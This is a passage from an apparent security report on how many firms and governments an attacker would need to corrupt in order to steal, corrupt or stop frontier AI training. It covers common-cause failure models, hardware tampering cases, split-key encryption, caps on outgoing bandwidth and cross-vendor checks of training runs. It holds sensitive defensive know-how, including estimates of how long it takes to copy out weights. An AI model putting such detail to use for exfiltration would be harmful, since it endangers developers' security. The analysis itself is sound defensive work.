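Counting by government instead of by firm changes the mixed fleet most. Nvidia, Google, Broadcom and Amazon are all American, so an attacker who would need three designers would need only one government. Adding a fourth American designer would raise the count by firm but not by government. Moving Trainium production to Samsung would not raise the count by government either, because the US could still stop every cluster through the designers.

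For the single-vendor cluster, recounting by government strengthens the case against relying on several memory makers. Samsung's estimated share of Vera Rubin's HBM4 is too small for it to stop more than half of the cluster unless Nvidia mixes makers within a package. But Samsung and SK hynix are both South Korean and together supply an estimated 85 to 100 percent, so the South Korean government would have enough coverage to do so however Nvidia distributes the stacks.

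If the foundry needs the designer's help, Taiwan cannot carry out the theft alone. It could still do so with South Korea, because Aspeed is Taiwanese and its controllers could in theory send out data held in Korean-made memory. This pair of countries is as doubtful as the pairs of firms it is based on.

A US developer may reasonably decide that its own government is not the adversary. Taiwan is then the only government that could stop the all-TSMC fleet alone, and making Trainium at Samsung appears to raise the number of governments needed to stop the fleet from one to two. But if most of the accelerators in all three clusters use South Korean memory, South Korea could stop the fleet alone and the number stays at one. Intel would be a better second foundry, if it could make the chips, because using it would not give a foreign government a new role. A developer in Europe or the Gulf would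 have to keep the US in its count, because the US government has power over nearly every accelerator the developer could buy.

China doesn't appear in the table because none of the firms it counts is Chinese. It could appear for stoppage in a cluster that uses Chinese optical modules, since Chinese firms are among the largest makers of them. If an inventory lists the module maker as unknown, it should list the government as unknown too.

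### How Arizona adds a government

A new factory can change which governments are involved without changing the firms. TSMC began volume production of 4-nanometre chips in Arizona in late 2024, and in October 2025 Nvidia and TSMC presented the first Blackwell wafer made there. TSMC designs the process, owns the plant and can give orders to its managers, so counting by firm would still give one foundry.

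Counted by government, the foundry row changes from Taiwan to Taiwan and the United States, because American officials now have physical control of a site that makes the accelerators. This doesn't lengthen the overall list for an all-Nvidia cluster, since the US already had reach through Nvidia. For accelerators designed by a Japanese firm and made by TSMC, the list would grow from Japan and Taiwan to all three countries if some of the chips came from Arizona, and each government would have more than enough coverage for theft.

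The effect on supply is the opposite. If each country's plants could meet the developer's needs alone, a government that wanted to cut off new chips would need the other government's cooperation. Arizona does not offer that protection yet. When it produced its first Blackwell wafer, TSMC's CoWoS packaging was still in Taiwan, so the wafer had to be shipped there before it could become a finished GPU. Rubin GPUs use a 3-nanometre process, which was not due to start in Arizona until about 2027. An operator should check the lot records of its own GPUs before listing the US in the foundry row.

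### What China asked Nvidia

Governments already consider that a chip vendor and its home state may be one actor. In July 2025 the US allowed Nvidia to resume sales to China of the H20, a weaker accelerator designed to comply with American export rules. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the chip. It cited US lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips and American experts' claims that Nvidia's location-tracking and remote shut-off technology was mature.

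Nvidia denied that its chips contain backdoors for remote access or control. The following week, its chief security officer argued that a kill switch built into a chip would help hackers and hostile states. The regulator published no evidence of a backdoor, and Chinese officials later discouraged local companies from buying the H20. Commercial motives may have contributed, since China wants its companies to buy domestic chips. But the security argument applied even if Nvidia was honest, because it rested on what Washington might require the company to do.

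The American proposal was the Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025 to stop smuggling. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains one way to check where a chip is. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a signal, and the chip replies with a cryptographic proof of its identity. The delay limits how far the chip can be from the server, since no signal travels faster than light. A reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must have come from within 1,500 kilometres.

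Accounts of what the Chip Security Act requires have varied. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version 42 to 0 in March 2026, and describes it as a light-touch bill that did not force firms to build in location tracking or remote shut-off. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, citing a release from the House committee on China, says the bill would have the Commerce Department implement location verification. The two accounts may differ over whether the chip itself must contain the mechanism or someone must merely be able to check the chip's location.

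The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that by November the Senate's annual defence bill included the Chip Security Act and two related measures. Nvidia was under scrutiny at the time over a Singapore firm, Megaspeed, and over espionage allegations that Beijing called unfounded. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reported in early December that congressional leaders had agreed to put all three measures in the final package. If the package passed, the Commerce Department would have to require a mechanism for location tracking or inventory monitoring in advanced AI chips sent abroad. Nvidia had also announced that specialist AI cloud companies outside the US would have to run its Fleet Intelligence software, which can show where their processors are if the US government audits them.

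The effect on a count depends on what the mechanism can do. A function that only reports location gives the US government information about a cluster but doesn't let it steal weights, corrupt training or stop it. A remote shut-off would let the US government stop, on its own, every foreign cluster whose chips have it, by design and without anyone breaking the law. Management software falls somewhere in between, because its maker can usually update it. An operator outside the US should give Fleet Intelligence its own row and find out what it can read and change. The dispute also shows that honest analysts can disagree about the same feature, because Washington regards location checks as protection against smugglers and Beijing regards them as a way for a foreign government to gain access.

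### Choose the unit, then report more than one

The unit to count should be the largest group the attacker could command or corrupt in one step. For a spy service that recruits employees, that is usually a person. For one that breaks into company networks, it is a site or a whole firm, depending on how well the firm separates its networks. For a government that issues orders, it is all the firms within its legal reach or on its territory, taken together.

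Since an OC5 attacker might use any of these routes, a published count should give at least the number of firms and the number of governments. It should include counts of people and sites only where the supplier has documented its internal controls. A firm's promise that several employees would have to cooperate can't raise its count above one, for the same reason that an unknown supplier can't count as a new one. If the counts differ, decisions about the cluster should use the lowest one that the attacker could exploit.

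For the mixed fleet, the full claim would read: "To stop all three clusters for a month, which requires disabling most of the accelerators in each, an OC5 attacker must corrupt at least one firm (TSMC), or three if it can corrupt only accelerator designers. Counted by government, the minimum is one (the US or Taiwan). The number of people it must corrupt is unknown." A developer that trusts its own government should also publish the figure with that government excluded, and name it.

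## Allow for causes that reach several firms at once

Besides a government, several firms may share a factory, a chemical supplier, design software or a circle of former colleagues. An attack or accident that affects any of these can affect all the firms that share it. Three firms that share a great deal may protect a cluster little better than one. Reliability engineers have been estimating this loss of protection for decades, mostly for nuclear plants.

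### What three independent firms would be worth

Mavroudis, Cvrcek and colleagues (2017), in *A Touch of Evil*, give the formula for the ideal case. They were designing a cryptographic device that stays secure as long as one of its chips is honest. If *k* foundries each have the same independent probability *p* of supplying a bad chip, then

Pr[secure] = 1 − *p*^*k*

If three foundries each have a 1% chance of failure and fail independently, the chance that all three fail is 0.01^3, or one in a million. Each added foundry makes joint failure a hundred times less likely, while the cost rises only in proportion to the number of foundries.

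The formula applies only to what Mavroudis and colleagues call non-crossing supply chains, and they rely on the device's operator to find suppliers that have them. They also concede that a firm buying finished chips cannot easily estimate *p*, because it may not know how or where the chips were made. Accelerator buyers have both problems. The designers' supply chains cross at TSMC, and nobody outside these firms has a good estimate of *p*.

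### The beta factor

The simplest correction splits each firm's failure probability into two parts. One part, a fraction β (the beta factor), comes from causes that the firm shares with the others. The rest comes from causes of its own. Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2022), in *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method*, call this one of the oldest models of common-cause failure. They write the shared part as βQ and the independent part as (1 − β)Q, where Q is the component's total failure probability. Using *p* for Q, the chance that all *k* firms fail is about

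β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)^*k*

The first term is the chance that a shared cause makes every firm fail. The second is the chance that they all fail separately. Only the second gets smaller as the operator adds firms. The table uses *p* = 0.01 throughout.

| Firms that must all fail | Independent | β = 0.01 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 0.0011 | 0.0030 |
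| 3 | 0.000001 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 | 0.0030 |
| 10 | practically zero | 0.0001 | 0.0010 | 0.0030 |

At β = 0.1, three firms are a thousand times more likely to fail together than the independence formula predicts. Adding a second firm cuts the risk by a factor of nine, the third cuts what remains by about 7%, and the next seven barely reduce it further. Solving 0.01^*x* = 0.001 gives *x* = 1.5, so the three firms give as much protection as one and a half independent ones. At β = 0.01, they give as much as two.

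If an OC5 attacker has a 50% chance of compromising each firm and β = 0.1, the shared term alone is 5%, so adding firms cannot bring the chance that all of them are compromised below 5%.

### When only some of the firms fail

A shared cause often takes down only part of a group, but the beta model assumes that it takes down the whole group. The alpha-factor model instead uses the fraction of failure events that affected one member, two members, and so on. Suppose engineers have records of 100 events in groups of three similar pumps. One pump failed in 95 events, two failed in three events, and all three failed in two events. The alpha factors are then 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02.

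Those 100 events contain 107 pump failures, 12 of them from shared events, so β would be 12/107, or about 11%. The beta model would count all of that 11% as triple failures. In these records, a shared cause disabled all three pumps only half as often as the model predicts. But shared causes disabled at least two pumps at about 14% of a single pump's failure rate, compared with the model's 11%. So the beta model overstates the risk of an attack that needs all three firms and understates the risk of one that needs any two.

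The usual alpha model treats every pair as equally likely to fail together, which does not suit the makers of HBM because SK hynix and Samsung have the same home government and Micron is American. Shorthill and colleagues use a modified beta model, from Kančev and Čepin, in which one component can belong to several groups, each with its own beta. For example, suppose β is 0.05 for causes that reach all three memory makers and 0.1 for causes that reach only the two Korean ones. With these invented values and *p* = 0.01, the chance of losing both Korean firms is about 0.0016, compared with 0.0001 if they were independent, and the chance of losing all three is about 0.0005. The model assumes that every firm has the same *p*, and each firm's betas must not add up to more than one.

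### How nuclear engineers look for shared causes

NUREG/CR-5485, a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission guideline, separates the cause of a failure from the coupling factor that spreads it. For example, a computer virus would be a cause, and a network connecting several factories would be a coupling factor. The guideline's coupling factors include design, hardware, installation, maintenance and environmental conditions. An engineer checks a set of similar components against the list and groups those with enough in common.

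A different brand name is weak evidence of independence. NRC's *Common Cause Component Modeling and Treatment of Cross-Unit Common-Cause Failures* warns that a different manufacturer may not mean a different design. It proposes usually keeping redundant generators in one group if analysts use the same failure data for them, even when they come from different makers. At one reactor, the emergency generators came from two manufacturers but formed a single group.

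NRC also describes a plant whose pumps had two kinds of drive, electric motors and steam turbines, so that one kind could work if the other failed. Both kinds used the same type of seal around the pump's shaft, called packing, and in 1998 it failed in both. Two accelerators from different designers have a similar shared weakness if they contain memory from the same maker.

The next table applies the checklist to chip firms.

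| What firms may share | Nearest coupling factor | Question to ask about any two firms | Example from the earlier counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundry | manufacture | Do the same factories or packaging lines handle both firms' chips? | TSMC makes Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs |
| Memory | a common sub-part | Do both buy HBM, or its base dies, from one maker? | SK hynix could supply every cluster in a mixed fleet |
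| Tools | hardware and maintenance | Do both use the same design software, machines, chemicals or service engineers? | Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens; ASML |
| Staff | installation and maintenance | Do the same contractors work at both, or do employees move between them? | A former TSMC engineer at Tokyo Electron got files from ex-colleagues |
| Law | environment | Could one government give orders to both, or cut both off? | Nvidia, Google, Broadcom and Amazon are all American |

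The last row covers supply as well as orders. In July 2019 Japan tightened export licensing for three chemicals used to make chips and displays. Samsung and SK hynix both depended on Japanese suppliers for these chemicals, so one decision put both firms at risk, although they kept their factories running.

A shared cause that the analyst can name belongs in the fault graph as its own entry, connected to every firm it could reach. Beta then covers the shared causes that nobody has found. Using beta for the named causes as well would count them twice, and NRC raises the same worry about reactor models that place one generator in several overlapping groups. In the fleet of three clusters where a second foundry makes the Trainium chips, the chance of losing all three was about 0.5% with independent 5% probabilities. A beta of 0.1 between the two foundries roughly doubles it, to about 1%.

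### Choosing a value for beta

No public data give a beta for foundries or chip designers. For hardware in nuclear control systems, Shorthill and colleagues describe a scoring method that uses judgement in place of missing data. An engineer grades eight defences, including separation, testing, safety culture and how people interact with the equipment, from A (poor) to E (ideal). Each grade is worth a number of points, and beta is the total divided by 51,000. All As give a beta of 0.3, all Bs about 0.07, and all Es 0.001.

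Because the points add up, one bad grade can dominate the result. The worst grade, A, for the way people interact with the equipment and the best, E, for everything else give a beta of 0.06, sixty times the ideal. An older method multiplies nineteen scores together instead. Shorthill and colleagues show that under that method one good defence can bring beta down to 0.083 even when the other eighteen are terrible. Adding suits a security count better, because an attacker can ignore eighteen good defences and use the one shared weakness.

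The method's upper limit of 0.3 comes from failures reported in engineering practice, so it describes accidents. For software, Shorthill and colleagues raise the limit to 0.999 because identical copies of a program contain identical defects. Accelerators from one designer that all run the same firmware are close to that limit. For two firms with separate firmware and no known shared supplier, 0.1 to 0.3 seems a prudent starting range. Anyone who uses 0.01 should explain which defences justify it.

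Observation can't settle whether firms fail independently when failure rates are very low. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at such rates for separately written programs used in aircraft and similar settings, and that subjective arguments are too weak to replace the experiments. Verifying a joint failure rate of one in a million would take about three million trials without a joint failure, and there are only a few advanced foundries to observe.

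### Twenty-seven programs with the same faults

The best-known test of independence comes from software. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the computer takes the majority answer. This works well if the teams make different mistakes. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) tested whether they do.

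Knight and Leveson had students at two American universities write 27 versions of a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more tests and compared the answers with those of a heavily tested reference program.

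The programs were very good individually. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 gave the right answer on more than 99.9% of the tests. Yet several programs often failed on the same input, and in the worst cases eight failed together. If the programs had failed independently, even at the highest rates these figures allow, the chance of eight failing together on any of the million tests would have been less than one in a billion.

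Knight and Leveson suspected that people make similar mistakes because some parts of a problem are harder than others. When they asked the students which parts were hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar. Supporters of N-version programming criticised the study, and Knight and Leveson wrote in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some critics had misdescribed it. The programmers were students, so the size of the effect may not carry over to professional chip designers, but professionals also find the same things difficult.

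Language models may strengthen this effect. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people are again experimenting with writing many versions of the same program, because the models make programs much cheaper to write. Two chip designers that used the same model to write firmware would have something close to a common author, even if their engineers never met.

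### What Google's storage failures add

Ford, Labelle and colleagues (2010), in *Availability in Globally Distributed Storage Systems*, followed tens of Google storage clusters, each with 1,000 to 7,000 machines, for a year. They grouped failures into a burst when each began within two minutes of the one before, and found that 37% of failures were in bursts of two or more machines. A random failure had only an 8% chance of landing in a burst by coincidence, so they were confident that most failures in bursts had a common cause.

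They also calculated that, with three copies of each piece of data, independent failures would make the data unavailable about once in 1.35 billion days. With the failure patterns that Google observed, this would happen about once in 6.8 million days, or about 200 times as often. Adding a fourth copy would make unavailability about 2,000 times rarer if failures were independent, but only about 20 times rarer with the observed patterns.

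The location of the copies mattered more than their number. Ford and colleagues estimated that two copies in each of two data centers would last about 77 times longer than four copies in one, even if recovery between the data centers took a day. That estimate assumes that the data centers share no power plant or network link, but the storm in Dublin showed that this can be false for two cloud companies in one region. The 37% is a share of machine failures inside one company, so it should not be used in the beta formula as an estimate for foundries.

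### Accidents in the chip supply chain

The chip industry has also had shared failures. On 3 August 2018, a virus spread through TSMC's factories in Taiwan. According to TSMC, its staff made a mistake while installing software for a new tool, and the virus spread when they connected the tool to the company's network. TSMC needed about three days to recover and at first expected to lose about 3% of that quarter's revenue. It said the virus had not compromised confidential information. A count by site would have treated the factories as independent, although their shared network exposed them to the same virus.

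The next accident came from a supplier's chemical. In early 2019 TSMC found that a batch of photoresist, the light-sensitive chemical used to transfer a circuit pattern to a wafer, contained a component that the supplier had treated abnormally. The defect ruined wafers at a factory in Tainan, and TSMC said it would reduce first-quarter revenue by about $550 million. TSMC did not name the affected customers, but press reports mentioned Nvidia, MediaTek and Huawei's chip unit, three designers with no common owner.

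The Blackwell packaging problem shows how a flaw can arise where two firms' work meets. Patel and colleagues described how the package can warp because the GPU's dies, the bridges connecting them and the layers below expand by different amounts when they heat up. In August 2024 they reported rumours that Nvidia had to redesign the bridges and the chip's top wiring layers. In October Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that the chip worked but that a design flaw had lowered the yield, and that the flaw was entirely Nvidia's fault.

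In all three cases, factories stopped or wafers failed, and the firms noticed. The cases show that accidents can cross factory and company boundaries, but they aren't enough to estimate a beta, which also requires a record of failures that stayed within one firm. Chipmakers don't publish such a record.

### The record of deliberate tampering

The best-known allegation about server hardware remains unproven. In October 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese operatives had put tiny chips on server motherboards made for the American firm Supermicro, and that the boards had reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. All three firms denied it in detail. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's NCSC said they had no reason to doubt Apple's and Amazon's denials, and an outside investigation commissioned by Supermicro found no malicious hardware. Bloomberg stood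 by its reporting and published more in 2021, but nobody has publicly produced an altered board.

Better-documented cases involve finished equipment. In 2014 journalists published an internal US National Security Agency document describing how staff intercepted network equipment on its way to selected customers, added surveillance implants and sent it on. In September 2024 thousands of pagers exploded in Lebanon after Israel had arranged for Hezbollah to buy devices containing explosives. Israel's prime minister acknowledged the operation two months later. The tampering relied on control of the pagers' supply and did not require altering a chip's circuits.

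Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of encryption machines, is probably the most relevant precedent. The Washington Post and the broadcasters ZDF and SRF reported in 2020 that the American and West German intelligence services had secretly owned the firm from 1970 and sold weakened machines to more than 100 countries. Buyers who thought they were trusting a private company in a neutral country were in fact trusting two foreign governments. SRF later reported that a second Swiss maker, Omnisec, had also sold manipulated devices. If that is right, a customer that bought from both firms for safety would have gained much less protection than it expected.

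No foundry is publicly confirmed to have altered the circuits of a mass-produced processor for an attacker. Mavroudis and colleagues cite several incidents involving chips, but their list can't serve as a count of successful attacks because it mixes suspected backdoors with accidental vulnerabilities, such as one in Intel's remote-management technology.

How reassuring the clean record is depends on how likely a case would be to become public. If *n* independent trials produce no events, the event's probability is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. Suppose twenty large chip firms had each gone twenty years without a confirmed case, which makes 400 firm-years. The yearly risk per firm would then be below 0.75% if every case became public. If only one case in ten did, the limit would be 7.5%. If cases almost never became public, the record would put almost no limit on the risk. Crypto AG's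 customers had decades of mostly reassuring experience while the operation was running.

The record is evidence that tampering with chips is not routine. Attackers seem to have found it easier to steal passwords, exploit software flaws and intercept parcels. They could change methods when a few very large clusters hold something a state badly wants, so past frequency is a weak guide to the risk at a frontier developer.

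### Attackers don't fail at random

Security researchers can object that this arithmetic treats an attack like a mechanical failure. But an attacker studies the suppliers, picks the weakest and tries again after a failure. Both *p* and a beta fitted to accidents would then be meaningless.

The objection is right about the numbers, but it makes the correction for shared causes more important, because the decision to attack is itself a common cause. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a capable state decides to target a developer. If it does, each of the developer's three suppliers has a 50% chance of being compromised, and if it doesn't, none is compromised. Each supplier's overall risk is 1%, as in the beta table, but the chance of losing all three is 0.02 × 0.5^3, or 0.25%, which is 2,500 times the independence figure. Even if the three suppliers shared no factory, staff or software, their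 joint risk would match a β of about 0.25.

It also seems better to keep the two probabilities separate, because the 2% is a guess about politics and the 50% is a guess about how well a firm resists. The 12.5% chance of losing all three firms is the relevant figure for a claim that begins "an OC5 attacker must corrupt at least", since such a claim takes the attack as given.

Costs can replace the probabilities, as in the earlier search for the cheapest set of firms. A shared cause then lowers the total cost of compromising several firms. If three independent firms cost 10 units each, an attacker needs 30. If one equipment supplier services all three, the attacker might need only 12 to reach them through it. Even without such a supplier, tools and contacts from the first firm may halve the cost of the other two, which brings the total to 20, the same as for two independent firms. The method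 always takes the lowest total, so it accounts for the attacker's freedom to choose.

The costs are guesses too, but analysts can often agree on which attacks would cost more, even when they can't agree on the amounts. They may not know whether penetrating a foundry costs $50 million or $500 million, but can still be fairly sure that penetrating a small service contractor with access to two foundries would cost less than penetrating both. That ordering is enough to put the contractor in the graph. Probabilities are still useful for accidents and for the parts of an attack that the attacker can't control, such as whether an engineer at one of the firms notices an odd test result.

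## Make a compromise need more actors

An operator can raise the number of firms a compromise needs without replacing its accelerators, by arranging the system so that a corrupt firm's attack fails unless a second firm is corrupt too. In a fault graph, this means replacing an OR gate with an AND gate. The baseline here is the all-Nvidia cluster, assuming a foundry can act alone. In that cluster, Nvidia and TSMC could each steal the weights, and four to six firms could each corrupt or stop training.

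### Split secrets among chips from different makers

Mavroudis and colleagues built a device called Myst, in which no chip ever holds a complete cryptographic key. Each chip in a group picks a random number, its share, and computes a public value from it. The group's public key is the sum of these public values. The private key is the sum of the *k* shares,

*x* = *x*₁ + *x*₂ + … + *x*ₖ

but no chip ever calculates that sum. Before revealing its public value, each chip sends the others a cryptographic fingerprint of it, so a dishonest chip can't wait for the others' values and then choose its own to suit. To decrypt a message, each chip applies its own share to the encrypted text, and the partial results add up to the answer.

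The key stays secret if a single chip in the group is honest, because the other shares reveal nothing without that one. It stays secret even if every chip is corrupt, provided the chips serve attackers who don't cooperate. The prototype put 120 commercial chips on one board, all certified for tamper resistance at FIPS 140-2 Level 4, the top level of a US government standard. The overhead was under 1% for decryption and signing, and it grows in proportion to the size of the group.

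The operator of a 120-chip board divides the chips into groups, and the number of points of trust protecting a key from theft is the number of separate supply chains in one group, not the number of chips. A group of three chips counts as three if each comes from a different foundry, but as one if they all come from the same foundry. Mavroudis and colleagues assume that the software on the chips is honest and that the operator chooses the chips well. If one programmer wrote the code for all the chips, that programmer is a single point of trust.

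Splitting the key makes decryption easier to block, since any chip in the group can stop it by not taking part. Myst can pass a key to a second group that shares no chips with the first. With two groups of three, a thief still needs all three chips in one group, but blocking decryption takes one chip from each group. A maker with a chip in both groups can block decryption alone.

In a training cluster, this method suits the keys used to encrypt checkpoints and those used to approve software for installation. It would stop the maker of a key-storage device from decrypting every stored copy of the model on its own. But the accelerators must still decrypt the weights to use them, so one compromised actor is still enough to steal the weights from the running cluster.

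Training itself can't realistically be split into secret shares this way. Decryption uses a short key whose shares combine by simple addition, but training multiplies secret weights by intermediate results that are also secret. Machines that each hold only a share of both have to exchange disguised copies of their shares for every matrix multiplication, and the functions between a model's layers require even more messages. Researchers have trained small models with such methods, but a frontier developer would need a full cluster for each share, and the clusters would spend most of their time waiting for one another.

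### Put a second firm at the boundary

A thief has to read the weights and also get them out of the building. The operator has little control over who makes the accelerators, but it chooses who makes the equipment at the edge of the building.

The draft SL5 standard puts the systems that use the weights in a weight enclave, an isolated part of the network inside one facility, and caps outgoing bandwidth in hardware at the enclave's edge. The table shows how long a thief would take to copy out the 2-trillion-weight model if they could use the whole allowance. The last column assumes a copy at a quarter of the usual precision, a possibility an operator should allow for when setting the cap.

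| Cap on outgoing data | 4-terabyte copy | 1-terabyte copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 9 hours | 2 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 4 days | 22 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 37 days | 9 days |
| 1 megabit per second | about a year | 3 months |

The enclave also has to send out legitimate output. If it produced a million tokens a second at two bytes each, it would need 16 megabits per second, enough to carry out the larger copy in 23 days. Thiergart and colleagues suggest sending less, for example by removing a model's intermediate reasoning before its answer leaves. They leave the size of the cap as an open question. They also want monitoring in addition to the cap, which matters because a patient thief could stay under it.

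The cap makes it harder for developers to train across several sites. They must move any data above the limit on encrypted drives, which may make distributed training infeasible, according to the draft. The cap must also cover every cable that leaves the enclave, including those of the management network, or the maker of the management controllers could still provide a way around it.

The network outside the enclave may connect several sites. On each link between them, the draft requires two encryptors from different suppliers, both certified to at least Level 3 of FIPS 140-3, the successor to the standard that Myst's chips met. The pairing comes from the "Rule of Two" in the US National Security Agency's programme for protecting classified data with commercial products.

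Stealing weights over the network would now take an accelerator-side actor, the maker of the rate limiter and the makers of both encryptors. That is four firms on paper, but the draft defines different suppliers as different manufacturers or companies and does not mention the foundries behind them. The smallest set depends on who fabricated the chips in the three devices:

| Chips in the boundary devices | Smallest set for theft over the network |
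|---|---|
| No boundary devices | 1: Nvidia or TSMC |
| TSMC made all three | 1: TSMC |
| TSMC made both encryptors' chips, another foundry made the limiter's | 2: TSMC, with the limiter's maker or foundry |
| One other foundry made all three | 2: that foundry, with Nvidia or TSMC |
| Three different foundries, none of them TSMC | 4 |

In the second row, TSMC would have to alter several customers' products so that they worked together, which is much harder than altering one. The cautious count is still one. Operators can usually avoid this case by having the rate limiter made at another foundry, because it is slow and simple enough for the older processes that several foundries offer. As before, an unnamed foundry counts as TSMC.

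The table covers only the network. A corrupt employee who could carry a drive out of the enclave would bypass all three boundary devices, so an attack would again need only two actors, the employee and an accelerator-side firm. Once an attack needs two actors, the analyst also has to consider how easily they could work together. NIST's *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025) proposes a metric for the severity of attacks that involve collusion.

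None of this helps against corruption. Either encryptor can still cut the link, and the draft also leaves open how to back up encryptors that block traffic when they fail. Suitable encryptors are already on sale, so adding a second supplier costs little more than a second device at each end of every link.

### Recompute samples on another vendor's hardware

The defence against corruption is to repeat some of the work on another designer's hardware and compare the results.

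*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud et al., 2025) describes a strong version of this for customers who don't trust the companies that rent them computing power. Two providers train the same model from the same starting point and publish hashes (short cryptographic fingerprints) of their checkpoints. If the hashes match and at least one provider is honest, the result is correct. If they differ, a referee finds the first training step where the runs diverge, then the first operation that differs within that step, and repeats only that operation. Repeating it takes roughly a hundredth of the computing resources that the model needs. With 20 checkpoints, finding the step means rerunning 1/20 + 1/400 + …, or about 5% of the training.

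If two providers run the same training and the developer compares their results, undetected corruption needs both providers, but training everything twice at least doubles the bill. A developer with 100,000 GPUs is unlikely to buy another 100,000 as a check, so it would have to recompute a random sample. If 1% of the pieces of work contain errors, the chance that *n* random checks miss all of them is 0.99^*n*, which falls below 5% at *n* = 299. If one piece in a million contains an error, the same confidence takes about three million checks. Sampling is therefore good at finding frequent corruption but likely to miss rare corruption, and a few extreme errors can do lasting damage.

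To check one piece of work, the operator loads the state saved before the step, repeats one group's share of the step, and compares the gradients. A saved state for the 2-trillion-weight model takes about 24 terabytes, counting the full-precision weights and the optimizer's averages, so 299 of them would fill about 7 petabytes. The operator should save states at unpredictable times so that nobody can tell which steps it will check. It would also need to check separately that the network added up the groups' gradients correctly.

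#### Why two honest machines disagree

Computers round the result of almost every calculation, so the order of the calculations can change the answer. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding 0.4 + 0.4 first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. A GPU divides a long sum among thousands of parallel lanes in a pattern that depends on the hardware, so two uncompromised machines can produce slightly different answers. *Testing GPU Numerics* (Zahid, 2024) ran more than 600,000 small test programs and found subtle numerical differences between Nvidia and AMD GPUs.

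*OPEN-1B* (2026) distinguishes determinism, where one machine gives the same answer every time, from reproducibility, where different kinds of machine give the same answer to the last bit. Cross-vendor checks need reproducibility. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), DeepSeek-V4's training system is deterministic from end to end. A developer with such a system can rerun a step on the same type of GPU to catch a faulty unit or a bad batch, but not a change that the designer put into every unit, because the rerun would repeat the error.

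Recent work has made exact agreement between different vendors' chips possible on a small scale. *CertiSum* (2026) trained a model of about 8 billion weights for 200 steps on AMD's MI350X and Nvidia's GB200, and the losses, weights and optimizer states matched to the last bit. With ordinary software, the two vendors' losses differed from the first step. The test used at most four GPUs and never split a sum between them, so it didn't cover the sums across many GPUs that a frontier cluster depends on. The *OPEN-1B* project covered more kinds of hardware, releasing tools that let anyone check any step of its pretraining run on Nvidia GPUs, Apple chips, or x86 and ARM CPUs.

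Making training exactly reproducible slows it down. *Taming Bitwise Behavior* reports that one set of rewritten GPU programs lost about 20% of matrix-multiplication throughput. Arun and colleagues measured around 60% overhead when they trained a 1-billion-weight Llama model on an Nvidia A100, which would stretch a three-month run to nearly five months. A method called Hawkeye may avoid this slowdown. *ReplayAudit* (2026) reports that Hawkeye reproduces Nvidia's matrix multiplications exactly on a CPU. If that extends to whole training steps, the cluster could keep its fast software and only the checker would be slow.

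The alternative to requiring an exact match is to accept small differences. *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) measured how much honest GPUs disagree on each operation and rejected results outside that range. The method added 0.3% to the response time of an 8-billion-weight model. In tests with deliberately altered results, none passed the measured limits, but up to 2.4% passed looser limits derived from theory. The tests used four GPU types, all from Nvidia, and checked finished models, where small deviations can't build up over thousands of later steps. *OVIG* (2026) applies a similar tolerance to the gradients of a training run, because exact replay is hard to use with heavily optimised software. For a developer worried about deliberate corruption, an exact match is much better evidence, because requiring one exposes any deviation in the checked step, whatever its purpose. The operator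 therefore doesn't need to know how many chips a backdoor would take.

#### Which second vendor

If AMD's GPUs check the training run, corrupting it undetected takes Nvidia and AMD together, or TSMC alone, because TSMC makes both companies' chips. Counting TSMC as enough on its own is more pessimistic here than elsewhere, since it would have to make two different designs produce the same wrong bits. Using Intel's own server processors for the checking avoids the dependence on TSMC, because Intel fabricates them. Memory makers, whose products are in almost every server, could also reach both sides, but they would have to cause matching errors in both.

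CPUs are slow at this work, but only a small sample needs checking. Suppose a step takes ten seconds and a CPU is 500 times slower than a GPU. One group's share, ten seconds on 144 GPUs, would take one CPU about 200 hours. A thousand CPUs could do all 299 checks in about two and a half days.

The machine that compares the results is also a point of trust. If it has an Nvidia CPU, Nvidia could corrupt the run and hide the mismatch, so a compromise would again need only one actor. It should contain no chips from the designer of the cluster or of the checking machines. The checking machines handle complete copies of the weights, so they must sit inside the enclave, which adds each of their makers to the firms that could help a thief.

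Two other approaches would avoid the need for a second vendor. A cryptographic proof lets anyone verify a calculation without trusting the machine that did it, but Arun and colleagues estimate that producing one takes at least 10,000 times as much computation as the calculation itself. Proving one training step of a 125-million-weight model took about 15 minutes. Trusted execution environments, protected areas of a processor that can attest to the code they run, need far less extra computation, but Yao and colleagues point out that they shift the trust to a single vendor.

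### Add a second foundry

If one of three clusters uses accelerators made at a second foundry, and the clusters share no other essential supplier, stopping the whole fleet takes two firms instead of one. This is probably the slowest measure here, because engineers lay out a chip for one foundry's process. Moving it to another means redoing much of the layout and testing, which usually takes more than a year.

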